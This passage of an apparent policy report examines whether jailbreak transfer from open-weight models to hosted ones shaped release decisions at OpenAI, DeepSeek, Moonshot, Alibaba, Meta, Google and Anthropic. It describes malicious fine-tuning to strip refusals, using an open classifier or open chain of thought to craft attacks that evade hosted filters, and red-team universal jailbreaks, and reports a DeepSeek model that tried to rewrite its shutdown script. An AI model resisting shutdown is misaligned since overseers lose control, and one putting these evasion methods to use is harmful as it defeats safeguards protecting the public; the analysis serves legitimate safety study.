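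The timing is also compatible with concern about transfer. By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's newest model. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would open it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta had also recently launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it kept closed. Publishing an older generation after its successor is on sale gives some protection against transfer if the two generations differ enough. It also protects income from the newer model, which would be enough to explain the timing. Meta did not explain the timing in its launch post.

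Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, cites a Bloomberg story in which Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. "Security" could include preventing misuse by hackers, theft by competitors and, conceivably, jailbreak transfer to Meta's other products. This is a stated safety reason, but it is too vague to test. It does not count as citing transfer, because Wang named no hosted model that he wanted to protect and no way in which published weights would endanger one.

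European law may also have influenced which models Meta opens. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risks, a threshold Constantin describes as the point where frontier models begin. The law therefore gives Meta less incentive to open its most powerful models than its smaller ones, whatever Meta believes about jailbreaks. Kitson thought Meta's strategy fitted these rules.

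### Gemma and Gemini

Google built Gemma from the same research as its hosted Gemini models. It released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024 and described its precautions the same day in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024). Google tested the models to the higher standard that it later described to NTIA. The tests covered fairness, privacy and effects on society as well as dangerous abilities. Google also released a toolkit to help developers build safer applications with Gemma.

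The higher standard is a documented safety reason that changed how Google tested the models, but Google did not say that it had delayed or withheld any version of Gemma as a result. It planned to keep exploring other ways of giving access, including staged releases and an API, but did not link those plans to a particular danger.

Google's account of its internal review helps explain why it did not discuss attacks on Gemini. Reviewers weighed the benefits of wider access to a particular model against the risk of misuse and the available ways to reduce that risk, so they could approve Gemma without considering Gemini. Google also observed that many safety tools assume restricted access and extra controls, such as filters on users' queries. A hosted model can have such filters, and Google may have trusted them to stop any jailbreak that came from Gemma, but it did not make that argument. It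 did not mention transfer from Gemma to Gemini in either the launch post or its comment to NTIA a month later. This silence is weaker evidence that the danger did not affect the release than if Google had raised the danger and dismissed it.

Google was unusually well placed to test for transfer. Before publishing Gemma, its staff could have searched for jailbreaks with full access to its weights and tried them on Gemini, first with Gemini's filters off and then with them on. They would also have needed a comparison group of testers who spent the same amount of time attacking Gemini directly. If the testers with Gemma's weights did no better, the weights would have added little to the risk. The result could well have been reassuring, because when outside researchers later replayed attacks between generations of Gemma, the attacks seldom drew harmful help.

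### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, released a trillion-parameter model called Large 4 in 2026. Kitson reports that it aimed to challenge Chinese dominance among open-weight models. A news report of a launch cannot show whether Mistral also considered the effect of jailbreak transfer on hosted models, or why it might have kept other models closed, so it is not enough to determine whether Mistral cited, dismissed or did not mention transfer in its decisions.

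## What decided the release of OpenAI's open-weight models?

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. It first tested whether a malicious user could train the larger one to be dangerous. The model stayed below OpenAI's own danger threshold and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI did not mention jailbreak transfer as a reason for or against the release, although one of its outside reviewers suggested a related test.

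### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's two best-known early release decisions came before anyone had shown that jailbreaks transfer between language models. OpenAI wrote in its comment to NTIA that in 2019 it was unsure whether people would use GPT-2 for malicious purposes such as writing phishing emails. It therefore released progressively larger versions, so that people could study each one before the next came out. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full model.

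In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API. It said the income would pay for its research and that it could respond to misuse by changing who had access. The safety concerns about GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both about misuse of the model being released. Jailbreak transfer could hardly have mattered for GPT-2, which had no safety training to get around and came out before OpenAI hosted any language model.

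OpenAI also thought about open weights as a way to compete. In an October 2022 email to the board, chief executive Sam Altman proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or someone else did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

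### Two postponements in 2025

OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss. Before then, Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open weights, but that not everyone there agreed, according to Willison. In spring 2025 OpenAI announced that it would release an open model within months. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that customers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

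OpenAI planned to release the model in June, then postponed it twice. The first postponement had nothing to do with safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Altman delayed the release by at least a month because of something "unexpected and quite amazing".

Altman announced the second postponement on Friday 11 July, a week before the new launch date. He said OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point, writing that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025).

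OpenAI clearly delayed its open-weight release for safety reasons. Altman didn't say what the high-risk areas were, but the documents OpenAI published with the models in August suggest they were biology and cybersecurity. The delay lasted 25 days. OpenAI had asked outside reviewers for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so their requests may explain part of the delay, though neither OpenAI nor the reviewers said so.

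When the models came out, OpenAI presented them as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) linked the release to the company's programme for helping allied countries build AI infrastructure. Altman spoke of an open set of AI tools developed in the United States and shaped by democratic values, which heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* read as a reference to Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to publish the models for these reasons, but it relied on its safety tests to decide whether it could.

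### Malicious fine-tuning, step by step

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all of OpenAI, described the main tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They noted that developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. But an attacker with the weights can train those refusals away, so the team did what an attacker would do and measured the result.

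They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, and used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the outputs its trainers want. The procedure had four steps:

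1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities.
2. To maximise its ability in biology, they trained it to browse the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist data. This included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find.
3. To maximise its ability in cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which a contestant has to defeat some form of computer security to find a hidden piece of text.
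4. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI hosted. In biology they also used three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

The team left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The table shows its results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

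| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Below the median expert's 42% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Above a rough expert score of 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
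| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | Lower | Higher than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach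 a 75% success rate on the professional set. Needing that many attempts might suit someone searching public code for flaws but would deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI based its decision on two questions. The first was whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b up to the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

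The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

The second question became easier to answer while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI found that they had caught up with gpt-oss. Each open release can thus make the next one look less risky. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could take open models to High or beyond, and advised developers to consider the total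 risk as well as the added risk.

Both questions, like Meta's risk thresholds, are about what the model itself can do for an attacker, so neither would cover the risk that gpt-oss helps someone jailbreak a hosted model.

OpenAI considered jailbreaks of hosted models in one part of its reasoning, the biology comparison. Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In effect, they assumed that attackers could already defeat o3's refusals, which makes the danger added by a weaker open model look small.

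Jailbreak transfer complicates this comparison. If people could use gpt-oss to find jailbreaks for o3, releasing gpt-oss would make the assumed misuse of o3 easier, and that would count as a risk of the release. The harm from o3 might have been limited, because even its helpful-only version was below High. Transfer to ChatGPT Agent would have been a greater risk, because OpenAI was treating that hosted system, launched in July, as High in biology.

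### What the outside reviewers covered

OpenAI asked three outside experts to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes included more training data on lab protocols and a new test with material the models could not have seen online.

METR published an account of its review. OpenAI wanted suggestions for bringing out dangerous capabilities more fully or for adding tests relevant to catastrophic risk. METR therefore looked only at whether the fine-tuning experiments were a good indication of whether the model could reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It did not assess the model's overall abilities, "nor did we evaluate the merits of releasing its weights". METR's involvement is evidence about the quality of the capability tests,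 but it does not show that an independent body approved the release or considered its effects on hosted models.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. METR thought OpenAI had addressed all six urgent ones at least in part. Its main remaining concern was the thresholds for High in biology and chemistry, which OpenAI said it had set in advance but did not share or explain how it had chosen. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft of the OpenAI paper at the company's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

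### Did OpenAI consider gpt-oss as a surrogate?

OpenAI clearly considered how gpt-oss would fit with its hosted products. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the open models "complementary" to them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it had used for o3, gave it a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT, and used its latest safety training methods and data. These similarities make jailbreaks more likely to transfer to the hosted models, and many of the strongest attacks that researchers developed on gpt-oss-120b later worked on GPT-5.

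The model card reports a test in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that a model should refuse and had another model grade the answers. Across four categories of request, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 96.0% to 98.2%, and the hosted o4-mini 97.4% to 99.1%.

These figures measure how often each model refuses, not whether jailbreaks transfer between them. Two models can have the same failure rate whether the same prompts or different ones defeat them. The test also used known jailbreaks, which an attacker could have tried on o4-mini without using gpt-oss.

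The model card also showed that the open models were worse than o4-mini at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one prompt-injection test, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78.0% of attempts and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. An attack that works on a weakly defended model often fails on a stronger one, so gpt-oss may have been a poor place to practise this kind of attack. That offers some reassurance about transfer, though OpenAI did not use the result that way.

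OpenAI left the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, largely unrestricted so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour. It also feared that penalising bad thoughts would teach the models to hide them. But someone who runs gpt-oss themselves can also read the reasoning that leads it to refuse a request, and might use that to design a jailbreak for a hosted model with similar safety training. OpenAI warned developers not to show unfiltered reasoning to their users, since it could contain unsuitable content, but did not discuss whether it could help someone jailbreak another model.

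OpenAI came closest to addressing the surrogate question when it rejected a reviewer's recommendation to measure what an attacker could achieve by combining models. The attacker would use a hosted model for the questions it would answer and an open model for those it refused. The recommendation probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since it was not among METR's urgent requests. OpenAI replied that hosted models already answered nearly all of its biology test questions, because most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. With so few refused questions left for an open model to answer, the test would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

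That is a reasonable objection to the proposed test, but it doesn't address the underlying worry. The reviewer recognised that an open model could add to the danger of a hosted one, and that the comparison with o3 could miss this. In the reviewer's proposal, the open model supplies answers that the hosted model withholds, while the hosted model's safeguards stay intact. This is not jailbreak transfer, so OpenAI's reply does not count as dismissing transfer. Transfer was not mentioned for the gpt-oss release.

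### A safety classifier with open weights

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two more open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. They label content according to a written policy that a developer supplies. Models like these can act as filters around a chatbot, and an open filter could serve as a surrogate for a closed one. If a hosted service used a similar classifier, an attacker could revise a harmful message until the open one labelled it harmless, then send it to the service. This could matter because a jailbreak that gets past a hosted model's refusals may still have to get past its filters.

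OpenAI addressed two other risks in the introduction to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). People might use the classifiers as chatbots, which OpenAI did not intend, so it tested whether they met its safety standards in that role. The classifiers might also have dangerous abilities, but OpenAI had added no biology or cybersecurity data and decided that the earlier worst-case tests of gpt-oss still applied. It did not raise the possibility that attackers could use the models to learn how to evade hosted classifiers.

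### OpenAI and open weights in 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss in 2026, or to have publicly explained a decision to withhold one. The releases OpenAI listed from 22 September to 4 November include no open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a major American lab that recently returned to open weights, but the description fits Meta, which released Muse Glimmer in August.

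In July 2026, OpenAI added its name to an open letter supporting open-weight models, which Microsoft had organised and 235 companies signed, according to Willison (2026). The letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe and that open ones let a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities. It also defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. Distillation is relevant to jailbreak transfer because training one model on another's output may make the first a better surrogate for the second.

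OpenAI also reportedly took a different position in private. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post about a New York Times story, which reportedly said that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models, especially Chinese ones. The summary lists intellectual property theft, distillation, safety and national security as the reasons. This account is third-hand, and "safety" could cover many things, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was worried about transfer.

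OpenAI's hosted models have become far more capable since it published gpt-oss. *Path to Astra*, dated September 2026, rates an OpenAI hosted model "Critical" in cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In August 2025, the strongest hosted model in the gpt-oss cybersecurity tests was o3, which was below "High". Attackers can still download the gpt-oss weights. A jailbreak that transferred from gpt-oss to a model like Astra would now be much more useful to attackers, although the age difference between the models may make transfer less likely.

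## What decides open-weight releases at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These three Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions largely determine which new models attackers can download as surrogates for closed models. DeepSeek and Moonshot have explained how safety affects what they publish, and both were concerned with misuse of the published model itself. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private in November 2026 and does not seem to have given a reason.

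Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that other start-ups want the kind of attention DeepSeek won to help them attract investors and staff, and that open models could bring customers to Chinese cloud services. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for these companies to serve many users while training the next model. Their cheap open models compete with American companies' expensive hosted ones. A jailbreak that transferred from a Chinese model to GPT or Claude would hurt those American companies, so a Chinese developer has little commercial reason to prevent it.

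The Chinese government could stop the releases but has not. Webster thinks it might if the models became a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy focuses on risks from the dual-use abilities of DeepSeek's own models, meaning abilities that people can use for good or harm. DeepSeek assesses a new model in five steps:

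1. It tests the model in four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.
2. It asks what the model can do, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists these three questions.
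3. It approves hosted service and open weights separately. A model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website and API does not automatically qualify for download.
4. If it plans to publish the weights, it also tests the model in all four domains with the hosted service's guardrails switched off.
5. In each domain, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers.

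The table lists the conditions for each tier, as described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. A red line is a level of risk DeepSeek treats as unacceptable.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
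| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek treats open weights separately because it has less control over a model once people can download it, and because the filters on its servers do not come with the weights, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek's own test appears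 milder than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, since news accounts say it removes the filters around a model but do not mention training away the model's refusals.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, security, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. But the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders may not be able to check how wide the margin was if it releases an L3 model.

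### A model that is L3 only in cyberattacks

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model in three domains (chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control) but hacks as well as the leading hosted models. It is L1 in those three domains and L3 for cyberattacks. Its average performance might be unremarkable, but DeepSeek does not use overall rankings to set tiers. One L3 rating is enough to trigger the strictest conditions, because anyone who downloads the model gets its hacking ability.

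DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website and API, with filters on hacking requests, if the model passed the separate assessment for hosted service. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek would have to test the model without those filters and compare the remaining risk of cyberattacks with its red line. If the risk was far enough below the red line, staff would record the margin and the committee could approve the release.

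If the risk was unacceptable, DeepSeek could pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If retraining reduced the model's hacking ability below that of the leading hosted models, the model would be L2, or L1 if its ability also fell below that of the strongest open-weight model.

A model's tier could also fall from L2 to L1 without any retraining if another company published a better hacking model first. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models had the same weakness. The red line at L3 should be a firmer limit, as long as DeepSeek does not move it.

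### Could the policy catch jailbreak transfer?

DeepSeek uses other companies' hosted models to judge how capable its own model is. News accounts of its release policy do not report that it also considers whether publishing weights would make those hosted models easier to attack. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the longer Chinese reports all describe the same four domains, each concerning what DeepSeek's model could do. On this evidence, jailbreak transfer is "not mentioned", though reporters may have left out a brief remark in a 12-page document.

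The tiers would be a poor way to control transfer even if DeepSeek were worried about it. A transferred jailbreak is most valuable when the hosted model can do much more than the open one. That gap is usually widest for L1 models, which get the lightest review. By L3, where DeepSeek's rules are strictest, the gap has closed and transfer would add the least harm, because an attacker could use the downloaded model instead.

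This arrangement is partly defensible, because another weak open model may not help attackers much if they already have several good surrogates. But a surrogate's usefulness depends largely on how closely it resembles the target, and DeepSeek's tiers measure ability. A small model trained on the output of a rival's hosted model could be L1 in every domain and still be the best available surrogate for that hosted model.

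When DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model it also hosts, attackers can practise on an exact copy, which puts its own hosted service at risk too. DeepSeek approves hosted and open-weight releases separately and could consider this risk when it does, but accounts of the policy mention only that people who download the model escape the filters.

Chinese developers rarely publish this much about safety. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy SemiAnalysis of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had public safety results, and only nine had them by the day the model became available. Developers may well have run more tests than they published. DeepSeek reportedly completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks without releasing the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek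 AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). Because Chinese companies publish so little, it is only weak evidence that a company didn't discuss transfer if its release documents don't mention it.

DeepSeek says it will use future model cards to report the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Those cards may show whether jailbreak transfer ever affects one of its release decisions.

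### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed an open-weight release for an explicit safety reason in October 2026. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Before the launch, it removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, it compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The results below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

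| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight hacking model at the time and DeepSeek had used this test, the cuts would have moved K3.1 Pro from L2 to L1 for cyberattacks. That fits Constantin's reading that Moonshot aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over K3, and it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

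Regulation may have been another motive. About a week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that help find software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to have influenced Moonshot's choices about training data, unless the company knew about it in advance.

Moonshot was concerned that people would use K3.1 Pro itself for hacking. Governments have also assessed the hacking abilities of its models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found the earlier K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. The British institute still warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create a lasting risk of misuse, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

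Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro was still worse at hacking than the best hosted models, so an attacker could get more help by jailbreaking one of those. Removing hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training would not prevent this, because a model can serve as a surrogate for developing jailbreaks without knowing how to hack. Removing the material might even give a would-be hacker more reason to attack a hosted model.

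The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If he is right, Kimi could be an especially good surrogate for Claude, because distillation could leave the two models open to the same jailbreaks. A developer worried about transfer would therefore want to check where its training data came from as well as what the model learned from it. The reports on K3.1 Pro mention neither such a check nor any concern about attacks on other companies' models.

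### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. According to Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the launch post does not mention opening the model. The post says only that smaller Qwen4 models, from the same lineage and trained with the same generation of techniques, will be open. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) also reports the promise of smaller open models but gives no reason for keeping Max private.

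Park notes that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first model in Alibaba's Max series with public weights. Alibaba kept the next Max model private, which was partly a return to its earlier practice.

Alibaba took precautions against misuse of Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures concern what people could do with Qwen4-Max itself, and Alibaba did not give them as a reason for withholding the weights.

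According to Radar Digital, Alibaba told Reuters that nothing in its own tests suggested the model would make dangerous tasks much easier for users. If Alibaba believed this, it had little safety reason to keep the weights private. It sells access to the model through its cloud service, and a free download would let other companies sell the same model. That is a plausible motive, but Alibaba has not confirmed it.

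Protecting Qwen4-Max from transferred jailbreaks is an even less likely motive for withholding its weights. TechNode reports that by 4 December Alibaba had released the weights of a much smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Attackers can now practise on a model from the same family as the hosted flagship, much as they could with Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. If Alibaba had withheld Max's weights to prevent transfer, it would probably have hesitated to release such a close relative, or at least explained why doing so was safe.

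## Have jailbreaks ever changed the release of a hosted model?

Jailbreaks have changed several hosted launches. In 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable class of model from the general public for about two months, until it had safeguards that it thought could resist jailbreaks. Before launching ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities that outside testers had reported. The testers were attacking the companies' own systems, and neither company mentioned open-weight surrogates in explaining its changes. The 2023 finding that jailbreaks transfer to closed models led to quick fixes, but press reports do not mention any company pausing a product.

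### The response in July 2023

Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that Zou and colleagues told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same week they published their paper, which gave the companies only a few days' notice.

All three companies promised further work. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy, said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was always trying to make its models more robust. Google said it had already built guardrails into Bard like those the research suggested and would keep improving them. Metz quoted Meta's general argument that open technology speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks, but no reply from Meta to the finding.

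Knight (2023) reported in Wired that all three companies had also blocked the published examples but had not worked out how to stop such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands.

Transferred jailbreaks clearly led developers to change hosted products in this case. But this was not a release decision, because the products were already on the market and the blocks did not affect who could use them or when. None of the statements Metz quoted mentioned the open-weight models on which the researchers had developed the attacks.

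Companies had less reason to pause a chatbot in 2023 than they would now. Zou and colleagues thought publishing their attacks would do little extra harm for the time being, partly because people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. They expected the danger to grow as models began to act on their own.

Companies said even less about some later research. Scientific American asked for comment on a study in which one AI model devised jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. OpenAI declined, and Anthropic had not replied by publication.

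### Extra protection for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with new defences against jailbreaks. It was the first model the company released under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections in its policy for catastrophic risks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company added the protections as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out.

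Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which keep working across many questions. Experts had told it that making a biological weapon takes a long time and repeated help, so an attacker would need a jailbreak of this kind. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

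Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks against an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, protected by the new classifiers. This and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found ways to fix the weaknesses. So jailbreaks affected how it released Opus 4, although the model's abilities prompted the extra protection, and Anthropic did not report a delay.

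Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this way only made sense if the results would carry over to Opus 4, at least for attacks on the classifiers, so Anthropic was relying on a kind of transfer from one of its hosted models to the next. It did not discuss whether outsiders might use someone else's open-weight model to prepare attacks.

One of Anthropic's measures could still help against such attacks. It hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and planned to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. This monitoring could reveal a jailbreak developed on any model once people began to share it, but not one that an attacker had prepared on a downloaded model and kept secret.

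### Attacks that carried over to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, so it had to show that its safeguards reduced the risk enough before it could release the product. In the system card, the safety document published with the product, OpenAI described several rounds of testing:

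- Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.
- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on testing and found three partial weaknesses, which got past some layers of defence but not all.
- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven.

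The British institute had first tested o3, an older hosted model, with an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI later reproduced the seven attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent and fixed them before release. Jailbreak transfer therefore appears to have affected a hosted launch, though only between two hosted OpenAI systems. The attacks may have carried over because the systems shared safeguards, and the institute did not need published weights to find them.

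The institute did have other advantages over an ordinary attacker. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it had given the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end, a universal attack on the full set of safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban them.

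That conclusion is weaker for an attacker who practises on a surrogate model, out of OpenAI's sight, although they would still have to test OpenAI's filters on the live product. The system card did not mention surrogates, though it was a natural place to discuss them, especially as OpenAI published gpt-oss only weeks later. It did list jailbreaks among the weaknesses an attacker might use, and said OpenAI would revisit its assumptions if unexpectedly capable models became publicly available.

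An outside commentary, *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, questioned the monitoring argument because a banned user can open another account. It also noted that once OpenAI had fixed the reported weaknesses, nobody outside the company could tell how hard it would be to find new ones.

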